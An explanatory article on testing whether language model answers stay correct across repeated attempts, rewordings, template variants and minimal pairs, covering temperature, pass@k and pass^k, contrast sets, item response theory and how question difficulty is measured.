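# Testing whether language model answers hold up across easy, hard and reworded questions

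## What it means for an answer to be robust

A large language model is a computer program that learns patterns from a vast body of text and then writes text in reply to users. Researchers usually measure how good a model is with a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers, and report the model's accuracy, the share of questions it answered correctly. That figure normally reflects one wording of each question and one attempt at it. But people who use a model word their questions differently, ask them more than once, and change details when their circumstances change. An answer is robust if it stays correct through such changes, provided that a person who could answer the original question could also answer the changed one.

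Most ten-year-olds can answer this question: "Pens come in packs of three at £2 a pack. I need 12 pens. What will I pay?" Twelve pens make four packs, which cost £8. A model that replies "£8" may still give a different answer the next time someone types exactly the same words, because models often choose their words partly at random.

### Why the same question can get different answers

A model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities, and the program then samples the next token, which means picking it at random according to those probabilities, as *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) describes. The program adds the token to the text, and the model computes new scores for the next one.

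Temperature controls how random the draw is. The program divides every score by the temperature before applying the softmax, as the programming site Real Python explains. If token i has score z_i and the temperature is T, the probability of token i is exp(z_i/T) divided by the sum of exp(z_j/T) over all tokens j. Suppose only two tokens have any real chance of following the words "You will pay £": "8", with a score of 3, and "6", with a score of 1. The model writes "8" about 88% of the time at temperature 1, 98% at temperature 0.5 and 73% at temperature 2. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of the top token approaches 100%, so programmers use "temperature 0" to mean that the model always takes the highest-scoring token.

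Runs at temperature 0 can differ, although in theory they should be identical. A company that serves a model to many users processes their requests in batches, and the batch size affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Computers round as they add, so a different order can give a slightly different score. In September 2025, Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, quoted an analysis from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab that identified varying server load, and hence varying batch size, as the main reason identical requests get different replies.

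These shifts are tiny, and they matter only where two tokens are nearly tied. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured them on several kinds of hardware and found significant variation for tokens with probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8, and almost none near 0 or 1. But if two nearly tied tokens swap order, the rest of the response can change. *M-GATE* (2026) notes that this affects reasoning models most, because they write a long chain of working before they answer, which gives an early difference more room to grow.

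Estimates of the size of the effect differ. Atil and colleagues (2025), as summarised in *PromptResponse* (2026), ran five models on eight tasks at settings meant to remove all randomness, and found that accuracy varied by up to 15% between runs. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide*, compared individual answers from repeated runs at temperature 0 and found that 0.2% to 4.9% of them differed in correctness. These findings are compatible because the first figure is a worst case for a whole test, while the second is a range of rates for single answers.

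A low temperature doesn't make answers correct either. It makes the model give its most probable answer more often, and that answer may be wrong. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) found that temperature 0 gave the best overall accuracy in 54 of 90 combinations of model and test condition, while a higher temperature was best in the other 36. The gap in accuracy between the best and worst temperature was usually small, with a median of about two percentage points on the shortest documents.

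Many current models no longer let evaluators choose the temperature. Anthropic's *Migration guide* says that Claude Opus 4.7 and later Opus models reject any temperature other than the default, and that temperature 0 "never guaranteed identical outputs" on earlier ones. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) warn that Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October, can also return an error when a request sets a temperature. OpenAI's GPT-5 does not let users set it either, so *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) ran GPT-5 three times on the same 43 items. The success rate was close to 96% each time, but the number of valid outputs changed between runs on ten of the items. To measure how stable such a model is, an evaluator has to ask each question several times and count how often the results differ.

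### Four properties that come apart

*Consistency* means giving the same answer to equivalent questions or on repeated attempts, whether or not that answer is right. *Robustness* means staying correct when the question is changed in a way that a competent answerer should be able to handle. *Adaptability* means changing the answer when a change in the question requires it.

A model can answer a question with perfect consistency and zero accuracy. If it multiplies 12 pens by £2 without accounting for the packs, it will give "£24", and it may do so every time and in every wording.

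A model can also have high average accuracy while its answers to each question vary between attempts. For example, two models could both have an accuracy of 90%. Model A answers nine questions in ten correctly on every attempt and always gets the tenth wrong. Model B has a 90% chance of answering any question correctly on each attempt. A benchmark that allows one attempt per question will tend to give them the same score. A user can learn which questions Model A gets wrong and avoid asking them, but Model B may fail on any question.

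In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) offer a measure that separates the two. They run each task several times, record the success rate p, and average (2p − 1)² over tasks. A task scores 1 if the model always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Model A scores 1 and Model B scores 0.64. A model that failed every task every time would also score 1, so the score means little without the accuracy. The measure also uses only success and failure, so a model that gave two different wrong answers, "£24" on Monday and "£6" on Tuesday, would count as consistent, though by the definition above it is not.

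### pass@k and pass^k

Two other measures apply to k attempts at the same question. Pass@k is the chance that at least one attempt is correct, and pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the chance that all of them are. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k is p^k.

Model B has p = 90%. If it makes four attempts at a question, all four fail with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.0001, so pass@4 is 99.99%. All four succeed with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, so pass^4 is 65.6%. Model B will almost certainly answer correctly at least once in four attempts, but about one time in three it will also give at least one wrong answer. For Model A both figures are 90%, because repeating a question never changes whether it answers correctly.

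Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, made pass@k a standard measure, crediting it to Kulal and colleagues (2019). They tested Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing programs, on 164 programming problems. Codex solved 28.8% of them with one sample each and 70.2% with 100 samples each. One of their example problems helps to explain the jump. A single sample solved it with a probability of only 0.005, but 100 independent samples would have a 39% chance of including at least one success. The best temperature also depends on the number of attempts. For one of their smaller models it was 0.2 for a single attempt and 0.8 for 100, since a higher temperature makes the attempts more varied and so more likely to include a correct one. The measure suits programming because automatic tests can pick out the program that works, but someone with an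 everyday question, such as one about buying pens, has no such test.

Customer service is closer to the buyer's position. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a model can handle requests such as returns and exchanges while following a shop's rules. It introduced pass^k, the chance that a model completes the same task in all k attempts. GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, completed about 61% of the retail tasks on a single attempt, but its pass^8 was only about 25%. If every task had had a 61% chance of success, pass^8 would have been about 2%. GPT-4o therefore completed some tasks nearly every time and others almost never, a difference that can't be seen in the 61% average.

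Evaluators do not know p and must estimate both measures from a limited number of attempts. If c of n attempts succeed, the standard estimate of pass^k is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain only successes. With nine successes in ten attempts, 126 of the 210 possible groups of four contain only successes, so the estimate is 60%. The estimate of pass@k is the share of groups that contain at least one success, which is 100% here. On average, using the observed 90% as p in p^k overstates pass^k, and the matching shortcut for pass@k understates it.

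### One question, changed in four ways

Repeated attempts leave the question alone. The other tests of robustness change it, and the pens question can show the main kinds of change.

| Kind of change | New version | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording | "Each £2 pack holds three pens. How much will I pay for a dozen?" | £8 |
| Template variant | "Pens come in packs of five at £3 a pack. I need 20 pens. What will I pay?" | £12 |
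| Longer problem | The original, with "The shop takes 25% off the total" before the final question | £6 |
| Minimal pair | "Pens come in packs of three at £2 a pack. I need 12 pencils. What will I pay?" | The question does not give enough information |

A rewording keeps a question's meaning, so a robust model gives the same answer to both versions. This is harder than answering one wording consistently. Faghih and colleagues gave the model Qwen-3 8B questions from a test of common misconceptions. When it answered the same wording twice, one answer was right and the other wrong 6.6% of the time. For two equivalent wordings, the figure was 17.2%.

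A template variant changes the names or numbers in a question but keeps the same steps. The answer has to change, so a model that has memorised "£8" fails. Whoever writes the variant must check that the steps are still the same. If 12 pens become 13, for example, the buyer needs a fifth pack and pays £10, but the problem now includes a rounding step that the original did not have.

The discount adds one step to the problem. A robust and adaptable model works out £8 as before and then takes off a quarter. If a model gets this version wrong, it may have made a mistake only in the percentage step, so the failure does not show that its first answer was luck.

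Two questions form a minimal pair when they differ by one small edit that changes the correct answer. Here "pens" becomes "pencils", and the question doesn't give the price of a pencil. An adaptable model points this out. It might add that 12 pens would cost £8, in case the buyer meant pens, and graders should decide beforehand whether to accept that. A model that replies only "£8" has followed the familiar pattern of the problem and missed the changed word.

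Tests need to check both that a model's answer stays the same when a question is merely reworded and that it changes when the correct answer changes. A program that always printed "£8" would be perfectly consistent and would pass the original question and the rewording, but it would fail the pencils version. A program that always asked for more information would pass only the pencils version. Evaluators therefore often give credit for a minimal pair only when the model answers both questions correctly.

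### From CheckList to current practice

Software engineers have long tested programs from the outside by checking their outputs against their inputs, which is called behavioural testing. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) applied this approach to language processing with a method named CheckList, which has three types of test. A minimum functionality test is a set of simple cases with known answers. An invariance test changes the input in a way that should not affect the output, such as swapping one city for another in a complaint about an airline. A directional expectation test changes the input in a way that should move the output in a known direction, or at least not in the opposite one. For example, adding "You are lame" to a message should not make a program rate it as more positive.

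CheckList tested three commercial services that label text as positive or negative. Google's service failed 20.8% of the tests that swapped locations and 34.6% of those that added a negative phrase. On sentences like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't", all three services failed 90% to 100% of the time. In a separate study, 18 language-processing practitioners spent two hours looking for faults in another model. Those given CheckList's list of abilities and its templates found an average of 6.2 significant bugs each, compared with 2.2 for those with neither.

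Invariance and directional tests take little work to prepare because the tester compares one output with another and needs no answer key. However, an invariance test measures consistency and cannot establish robustness, because a program can pass by giving the same wrong answer before and after the swap.

Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, studied the opposite case, where the answer should change. They asked experts to make small edits to existing test questions from ten datasets, usually changing the correct answer, and called each group of edited questions a contrast set. The idea extends the minimal pair from linguistics, two words that differ in a single sound and mean different things. On DROP, which tests reasoning about numbers in a passage, a strong model's score fell from 79.9 on the original questions to 54.2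 on the edited ones, and it got every question in a set right only 39% of the time. They called this figure "contrast consistency", although the answers must be correct, not just consistent with each other.

To check whether the edited questions were just harder, Gardner and colleagues answered samples from four of the datasets themselves, with nobody answering questions they had written. On film reviews, human scores fell only from 94.3 to 93.9, while the model lost 9.6 points. On Quoref, a test of working out whom a passage refers to, human scores fell by 6.8 points and the model's by 15.1, so added difficulty may account for some of the model's loss there. Gardner and colleagues also warned that contrast sets have only "negative predictive power", because a failure shows that a model has missed something, while a pass shows only that it can handle the edits somebody thought of making.

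Models in 2020 mostly answered by choosing a label or picking out a phrase, without random sampling. Today's models sample their answers, so evaluators now both vary the question and repeat it. Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task and then on five rewordings of its instructions. The tasks came from τ-bench and from GAIA, a set of research and file-handling jobs. Accuracy rose much faster than reliability over that period. Most models handled tool failures well, but they varied widely in how well they handled rewording.

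The finding on consistency could hide some real improvement. Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to 0 where they could, but the reasoning models do not accept that setting and ran at their defaults. Variation in the older models therefore came from the hardware alone, while variation in the reasoning models may also have come from ordinary sampling. The study's score for rewording has a different weakness. It divides accuracy on the reworded tasks by accuracy on the originals, so a model that lost ten tasks and gained ten others would get a perfect score. Changes do offset one another in this way. In Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), *Same Question, Different Answers*, rewording typically moved overall accuracy by no more than five points, while up to 23% of individual questions switched between right and wrong.

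## How the difficulty of a question is measured

When a model answers one version of a question correctly and another wrongly, it may have failed because the wording changed or because the second version is harder. Evaluators therefore need to measure difficulty, which is how likely a stated group of people or models is to answer a question wrongly. The group has to be stated because the same question can be easy for one group and hard for another. In *Do LLMs and Humans Find the Same Questions Difficult?*, Sugiura, Yamada and colleagues (2025) give an example from a Japanese quiz game, which asks for the portable light, popular with campers, whose name comes from the Ancient Greek word for "torch". The answer is "lantern", and 67% of players got it, but GPT-4o often replied "torch".

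### Five measures

The most direct measure of how hard a question is for people is the human error rate, the share of a group that gets it wrong. Estimating this rate takes many answers. In the medical licensing data used in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025), more than 300 medical students had tried each question. The rate also depends on who is in the group, since practising doctors would presumably find some of the same questions easier and others harder.

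Expert labels take less work to collect than students' results. A teacher reads the question and marks it easy, medium or hard, or assigns it to a school year. The label is the teacher's prediction of how students will do, and it can be wrong.

Evaluators can also measure difficulty by counting the steps in a worked solution. The pens question from the previous section takes two steps, dividing 12 by 3 to get the number of packs and then multiplying by £2. The count doesn't reflect how hard each step is, so it works best when the problems are of one kind and their steps are alike, as with puzzles whose difficulty depends on their size.

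Another option is to measure how long a skilled person takes to answer. This puts very different tasks on one scale, in familiar units. But a task can take a long time without being difficult, such as an hour spent copying out a long list. Time also doesn't show how hard a trivia question is, because a person takes a few seconds whether or not they know the answer.

The last measure is the error rate across many models. It takes little work, because public leaderboards already hold thousands of models' answers to the same questions.

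These measures often disagree. Researchers usually compare them with Spearman's rank correlation, written ρ (rho), which is 1 when two measures put the questions in the same order, 0 when the orders are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, compared several measures with how hard the questions were for models. For the number of steps, ρ was 0.49 on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, but −0.08 on MATH, which draws on competitions. Counting steps may fail on MATH because a step in a competition problem can be anything from simple addition to a difficult insight. For the length of the answer, ρ was 0.56 on MATH but −0.28 on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions. School year and expert ratings mostly correlated weakly with difficulty for models.

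### Item response theory

Error rates are hard to compare when different groups answered different questions. If strong models miss one question 30% of the time and weak models miss another 30% of the time, the first is probably harder, although the rates are equal. Item response theory, which came from educational testing, deals with this by estimating the ability of every answerer and the difficulty of every question together. A common version, which *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) traces to Lord (1952) and Birnbaum (1968), uses this formula:

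P(correct) = 1/(1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ (theta) is the answerer's ability and b is the question's difficulty, both on the same scale. The letter a is the question's discrimination, or how sharply the chance of a correct answer rises with ability. The function exp(x) is e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. When ability equals difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is 50%.

Suppose a model has an ability of θ = 2 and the questions have a discrimination of 1. On a question with difficulty b = 0, θ − b is 2, so the model's chance of success is 1/(1 + exp(−2)), or about 88%. On a question with b = 3, θ − b is −1, so the chance is 1/(1 + exp(1)), or about 27%. If the discrimination were 2, the chances would be about 98% on the easier question and 12% on the harder one. Questions with high discrimination are useful because they separate answerers just above a given ability from those just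 below it.

Many studies use the Rasch model, which gives every question a discrimination of 1 and leaves only ability and difficulty to estimate. Evaluators put right and wrong answers in a table, with a row for each model and a column for each question, and a program finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the table. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the scale has no natural zero or unit. For example, adding 1 to every θ and every b would leave all the probabilities unchanged. Researchers fix the scale by convention, often by setting the average ability to 0, so a difficulty of 3 in one study need not match a difficulty of 3 in another.

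If every language model has answered every question, the Rasch model ranks the questions in the same order as their error rates. It also provides a scale for predicting results and a way to combine data from language models that answered different questions.

A difficulty score shows how hard a question is for models, but not why they fail it. In *What Makes Something Hard(er)?*, Cui, Debelak and colleagues (2026) estimated the difficulty of GSM8K's 1,319 test questions from the answers of 5,000 models, then used a language model to propose what the hard ones had in common. Questions in which one intermediate result feeds the next were about 1.5 units harder than the rest. Questions whose official answer was faulty were 3.7 units harder. These faulty questions made up only about 1% of the test, but on a Rasch scale, 3.7 extra units would cut a model's chance of being marked correct from 88%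 to 15%. A very high difficulty score is therefore a good reason to check the answer key.

### When one scale does not fit every model

The formula gives each answerer a single ability, θ, for every question, so whichever of two models has the higher θ must have the better chance on all of them. Suppose one model answers 90% of maths questions and 40% of music questions correctly, while another answers 40% of the maths and 90% of the music. The first model would need the higher θ to fit the maths results but the lower θ to fit the music results. If there are equal numbers of maths and music questions, the formula can only give both models the same θ, and it will then mispredict how each does in both subjects.

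Models with almost the same accuracy can do well on different kinds of questions. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, studied 1,348 models on 5,761 questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. Two of the models, OpenBuddy and Smaug, had accuracies of 64.97% and 64.85%, but OpenBuddy did better on the order of adjectives and Smaug did better on logic puzzles about three objects.

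The unevenness can depend on the letter of the correct option as well as on the subject. Luo and colleagues also compared two variants of the model Mistral 7B on 250 questions about humorous misspellings of names. One variant got 109 right and the other 113, but the first was about 30 percentage points better when the correct option was A, and the second was about 35 points better when it was C. A single scale of ability or difficulty can therefore partly reflect a model's tendency to choose a particular letter.

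To study such patterns, Luo and colleagues added a map to the Rasch model. Each language model and each question gets a position, and the further apart they are, the lower the predicted chance of a correct answer. The questions from a task on following directions formed two clusters, the 145 whose answer was "No" and the 105 whose answer was "Yes". The researchers then estimated how much each model's tendency to favour certain answers contributed to its score. Two models' totals differed by only 14 correct answers, but removing that contribution moved their ranks by hundreds of places in opposite directions.

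Other researchers defend the single scale. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) argues that it may suit language models better than people, because the models all learn mainly by predicting internet text. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) accepts that the single-scale assumption never quite holds but considers it good enough when one factor dominates the results. The assumption is reasonable for sorting thousands of models from weak to strong, where overall ability differs widely, but much less safe for comparing two models of similar strength or predicting whether a particular model will answer a particular question correctly. Some versions, such as the one described in *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?* (2026), give each model several abilities, but they require estimating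 more quantities from the same answers.

### How far people and models agree

A model might predict which questions people find hard without finding the same questions hard itself. Li and colleagues tested both the models' predictions and the models' own difficulty with the questions on four exams: the US medical licensing exam, a Cambridge test of English reading, and the verbal and maths parts of the SAT, an American college admission test.

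For the predictions, they showed 21 models each question with its correct answer, asked how difficult it was, and compared the replies with difficulty levels based on real students' results. GPT-4.1 had the highest average correlation (ρ), at 0.44. GPT-5 had 0.34, although it was better than GPT-4.1 at answering the questions. Advanced models tended to rate questions as easier than students found them. In *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?*, Zhou and Xu (2026) report the same tendency on a large reading and writing test, where more capable models treated most questions as easy.

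Li and colleagues also told the models to take the role of a weak, average or strong student. Averaging GPT-5's original rating and its ratings in these roles raised its ρ to 0.47. They attributed the gain to averaging out noise, because the models played the roles poorly. When told to answer as a weak student, the models usually scored within about one percentage point of their normal accuracy.

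Li and colleagues then fitted a Rasch model to the 21 models' own answers to estimate how hard each question was for them. The correlation with student difficulty ranged from 0.13 on the medical exam to 0.39 on SAT maths. Averaged over the four exams, it was 0.28, the same as for the models' difficulty ratings, although Li and colleagues conclude that models' failures match student difficulty even less well than their ratings do. About 76% of the medical questions were solved by at least 90% of the models, and questions that nearly every model gets right are almost impossible to rank by difficulty. This is a simpler explanation for the low medical correlation than models and students finding different questions hard.

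Agreement is somewhat higher on competition maths. *RIDE* (2025) compared expert difficulty levels with the average accuracy of 35 models at each level and found a correlation of −0.52. The correlation is negative because accuracy falls as difficulty rises.

Word puzzles allow a comparison with far more people. In the *New York Times* Spelling Bee, players get seven letters and look for words of at least four letters that include the central one. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (Tuck and Verma, 2025) compares the words that models and people missed in 58 puzzles, each with results from 10,000 solvers. It covers Qwen3 models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5-mini in 39 configurations. The correlation (ρ) was between 0.28 and 0.42, depending on the model.

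Some of the misses are surprising, such as "data", which about 91% of solvers found and the models missed 94% of the time. Thirty of the 39 configurations were Qwen3, but a miss rate that high means that most of the other nine missed it too. However, solvers could look at hints, including a grid that gave the number of remaining words by first letter and length. The models had no such grid, so a model that missed "data" may have stopped looking too soon.

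People and models can also find different questions hard because they know different things. Sugiura and colleagues sorted 3,968 Japanese quiz questions by whether the answer had an entry in Wikipedia. GPT-4o got 96.6% right when the answer had its own article and 87.3% when it had no entry at all. People got 41.9% and 40.5% right. The human scores are low partly because players could buzz in before the question ended, so it is more useful to compare the gaps, which are about nine points for GPT-4o and one for people.

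In *When Trivia Is Not Trivial*, Mosolova and Seddah (2026) gave 30 freely downloadable models 8,640 multiple-choice questions in French, labelled beginner, confirmed or expert. Average accuracy was 60% on beginner questions, 52% on confirmed and 48% on expert. Five French speakers then answered the same questions on the models' six best and six worst topics. On the worst topics, the speakers' accuracy fell gradually from beginner to expert questions, while the models' accuracy stayed close to the 25% expected from guessing at every level.

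A model with no knowledge of a topic would plausibly fail its beginner questions too, but Mosolova and Seddah's choice of topics made this result likely. They selected topics with low model scores, and accuracy that is already close to guessing can hardly fall further on harder questions. People's accuracy might also stay the same across difficulty levels on the topics they know least about, but the study did not test this. The comparison had only five participants, and Mosolova and Seddah themselves call it a pilot.

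Stronger models can also solve some questions that people fail. *The Shared Word* (2026) compared models with people on Dutch word puzzles. Models generally did better on the puzzles that more people solved, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles on which all three human attempts had failed. The researchers inspected these cases by hand and found no single cause.

### Reading difficulty from inside a model

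A model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes as it processes a question, may contain information about difficulty that does not appear in its replies. A linear probe is a formula that makes a prediction from a weighted sum of these numbers, and here it is used to estimate how hard the question is.

In *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, Lugoloobi and Russell (2025) trained probes on 60 models and tested them on held-out questions. The best probe reached a ρ of 0.88 on problems from American school maths contests and 0.81 on problems from programming contests. The difficulty labels for both came from human results. On GSM8K, where the labels came from models' results, the best probe reached 0.58. They conclude that models represent how difficult questions are for humans better than how difficult they are for models.

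The comparison does not settle this, because the questions differed as well as the labels. Contest problems range from routine to very hard, while GSM8K contains only school word problems, so there may be less variation in difficulty for a probe to detect. A fairer test would use both kinds of label on the same questions. The probes' 0.88 also does not mean that models contain far more information about difficulty than GPT-4.1's 0.44 suggests. The probes were trained on hundreds of labelled examples and tested on different questions, whereas the models in Li and colleagues' study rated difficulty without any examples.

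Lugoloobi and Russell also found that the direction a probe identifies affects a model's behaviour. They tested this on only one small maths model. When they shifted its activations towards "easy" as it worked, it solved more problems and its answers rambled less.

### Training at one level and testing at another

Developers want to know whether training a model on easy questions makes it better at hard ones, since hard questions with reliable answers are expensive to produce. Among earlier studies, Hase and colleagues (2024) found that easy training data worked almost as well as hard data on hard tests, while others found that the hardest examples helped most. Kordi and colleagues suspected that this disagreement came partly from using human judgements of difficulty, and set out to measure difficulty from models alone.

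They collected the answers of more than 4,000 models to each of six benchmarks, fitted a Rasch model to each benchmark, and sorted each benchmark's questions into ten equal groups from easiest to hardest. As a check, they tested Qwen3 models, whose answers they had not used to set the difficulties, and found that accuracy fell steadily from the easiest group to the hardest. They then took seven fairly small models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, trained each on one group at a time, and tested it on the other nine.

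Training helped most on groups of questions similar in difficulty to the training questions, and it helped less as the gap widened. When the gap was large enough, some models did worse than before training. On BIG-Bench Hard, for instance, training on the hardest questions lowered accuracy on the easy ones. But training barely helped at any level on ARC, a set of school science questions. On GSM8K, the Qwen models improved moderately across levels, while the Llama models mostly did not.

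These results are good evidence against assuming that gains will spread, but the study's design may have understated how far they can. A tenth of GSM8K is only about 130 questions, which is little to learn from. Questions with faulty answers should also be concentrated in the hardest group. If the 1% that Cui and colleagues identified were all there, they would make up a tenth of that group, and the model would be training on mistakes. Kordi and colleagues also used only supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce the answers it is given. Gains from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching correct answers through its own working, might spread differently.

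### Choosing a measure

The right measure depends on what an evaluator wants to find out.

| Question | Suitable measure |
|---|---|
| Has a change made a question harder for people? | Human error rates on both versions |
| Does a model fail where its users would expect it to succeed? | Error rates among people like those users |
| Which questions best separate strong models from weak ones? | Difficulty and discrimination, estimated from many models |
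| How long a piece of work can a model complete? | The time a skilled person needs |
| At what size does a model start to fail on one type of puzzle? | The number of steps |
| How hard is a new question that nobody has answered? | Expert labels, until there are results to replace them |

An evaluator who estimates difficulty from models' results should leave out the model being tested. Otherwise that model's own mistakes help label questions as hard, which exaggerates how much worse it does on hard questions. The estimates also go out of date, because a question that most models got wrong in 2024 may be easy for current ones.

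Model error rates are a poor way to judge whether a changed question is a fair test of robustness. Suppose that most models reply "£8" when the buyer asks for pencils instead of pens, but nearly everyone who can solve the pens question notices that the price of pencils is missing. The pencils question is then harder only for models, which is the weakness the test was meant to find. Judged by the models' error rate, the question would simply look hard, and a model's failure on it might seem excusable.

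## Asking the same question in different words

A rewording test is fair only if all versions of a question mean the same thing and the grader applies the same standard to every reply. Much of the disagreement between studies comes from differences in how well they met these conditions.

### Making and checking the rewordings

Faghih and colleagues used nearly the same procedure in *Same Question, Different Answers* and in their later study, *Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide*:

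1. A language model, GPT-4.1-mini, rewrites each benchmark question several times. Some of its instructions ask for a new structure, such as a different order of clauses, and others ask for a tone, such as casual or formal.
2. A program drops near-copies. It counts the words a rewording shares with the original, divides by the length of the shorter text and discards any rewording that scores above 0.8. "Each £2 pack holds three pens. How much will I pay for a dozen?" shares eight of its 14 words with the original pens question. It scores 0.57, so it stays.
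3. Language models check the meaning. One or more of them judge whether the two versions ask the same thing, make the same assumptions and have the same answer. Another, trained to tell whether one sentence follows from another, checks that each version implies the other. The researchers discard any rewording that fails.
4. The model under test answers the original and all the remaining rewordings, usually at temperature 0 and with every other setting fixed.
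5. A grader marks each reply. On maths questions it treats equal numbers, such as 0.25 and 1/4, as the same answer. On factual questions it can also mark a reply as "not attempted", for a model that declines to answer.
6. The researchers compare the results question by question as well as on average.

The most important check is that the new wording keeps the original meaning. A model might reword the pens question as "Pens cost £2 and come in packs of three. What do 12 cost?" A reader could take £2 as the price of one pen and answer "£24", so that answer would not be evidence of a weakness in the model being tested.

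In *Same Question, Different Answers*, GPT-4.1-mini both reworded the questions and judged whether the rewordings kept the original meaning. Human reviewers agreed with its judgments on 92% to 98% of about 1,250 question pairs, depending on the benchmark. In the later study, Faghih and colleagues used two other models, GPT-5 and GPT-5.4-mini, as judges, and human reviewers agreed with them on 97% to 98% of 1,072 pairs.

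Even a low rate of faulty rewordings adds up when a model must answer every version correctly. On GSM8K, people disagreed with the later study's checks on 2.3% of pairs. If 2.3% of rewordings changed the meaning, a question with six rewordings would have about a 13% chance of including at least one faulty version. The real effect is probably smaller, because some of the disagreements will be human mistakes and a small change in meaning may not change the answer.

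### Accessibility, Access@k and Reliable@k

Faghih and colleagues define the accessibility of a question, written A, as the chance that a model correctly answers a randomly chosen equivalent wording of it. They estimate it from the share of tested wordings the model gets right. If a model answers six of eight wordings correctly, the question's estimated accessibility for that model is 75%.

Two measures then summarise a whole benchmark, where E means the average over all its questions:

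Access@k = E[1 − (1 − A)^k]

Reliable@k = E[A^k]

Access@k is the chance that a model correctly answers at least one of k randomly chosen wordings of a question. Reliable@k is the chance that it correctly answers all k. They work like pass@k and pass^k, except that every attempt uses a new wording.

Suppose Model A and Model B both have a mean accessibility of 60%. Model A answers six questions in ten correctly in every wording and always fails the other four. Model B has a 60% chance of success on any wording of any question. Model B fails all five wordings of a question with probability 0.4^5, or about 1%, so its Access@5 is about 99%. It gets all five right with probability 0.6^5, or about 8%.

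| | Mean accessibility | Access@2 | Reliable@2 | Access@5 | Reliable@5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Model B | 60% | 84% | 36% | 99% | 8% |

As with pass@k and pass^k, a programmer who can test every attempt would prefer Model B, and someone buying pens would do better with Model A.

The evaluator has to raise each question's accessibility to the power k before averaging. Raising the 60% average to the fifth power would give 8% for both models, which is far too low for Model A.

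At k = 2 the two measures always add up to twice the mean accessibility, because 1 − (1 − A)² + A² equals 2A. Both rows of the table give 120%. So if two models have the same mean, one can lead on Access@2 only by trailing on Reliable@2 by the same amount. For larger k the trade-off is not exact, but Faghih and colleagues prove that the two measures still rank the two models in opposite orders under a simple condition, which concerns the share of questions that reach each level of accessibility. If one model has the larger share at every level below a single crossing point and the other has the larger share at every level above it, the first does at least as well on Access@k and the second at least as well on Reliable@k.

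A model can get a high Access@k by guessing. If it picked at random among four options each time, it would have a 76% chance of being right at least once in five wordings. This matters less when the answer is a number or a name, which is hard to guess.

### How often the answers change

*Same Question, Different Answers*, by Faghih and colleagues, tested 13 models, from the tiny Qwen3 0.6B to GPT-4.1. The questions came from GSM8K, MATH-500 (competition problems), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and SimpleQA (obscure facts). A model's average accuracy across all the wordings was never more than 7.3 points from its accuracy on the original questions.

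The much larger figure given earlier, up to 23%, is the share of individual questions on which the most common result across all wordings differed from the result on the original. Across the two maths tests, Qwen3 0.6B had the highest rate, on MATH-500. On GSM8K, using the most common result raised GPT-3.5's score by only 1.5 points, but the two results differed on 12.7% of questions. GPT-4.1's rate on GSM8K was 3.1%, although 15% of questions had at least one wording that gave a different result from the rest.

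The factual tests count "not attempted" as a separate result, so their equivalent figures need more careful reading. Qwen3 1.7B got about 1% of SimpleQA questions right, yet its results conflicted on 47% of them. Nearly all of those conflicts must have been between a wrong answer and no answer. The model was still inconsistent in those cases, but rewording the question would not have given a user a correct answer.

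All 13 models did worse on the reworded GSM8K questions than on the originals, with averages 3.3 to 6.4 points lower. GSM8K has been public since 2021, so the models may have seen the original wordings in training. Faulty rewordings are another possible cause, and they would lower every model's score by a similar amount, which is roughly what happened. In the later study, which had stricter checks that the rewordings kept the original meaning, the gap was only about two points for the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and GPT-4.1 models. The smaller gap suggests that faulty rewordings caused part of the drop in the earlier study, although the two studies did not use exactly the same questions.

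Models often answered a question incorrectly in its original wording but correctly in another, which Faghih and colleagues took as a sign that the models had knowledge the original wording failed to draw out. To draw it out, they had seven models reword each SimpleQA question themselves before answering. Six of the seven got more questions right, but the gains were small and some came with a large rise in wrong answers. GPT-3.5's correct answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3%, while its wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2%, because it declined to answer far less often. Much of its gain may have come from guessing more often.

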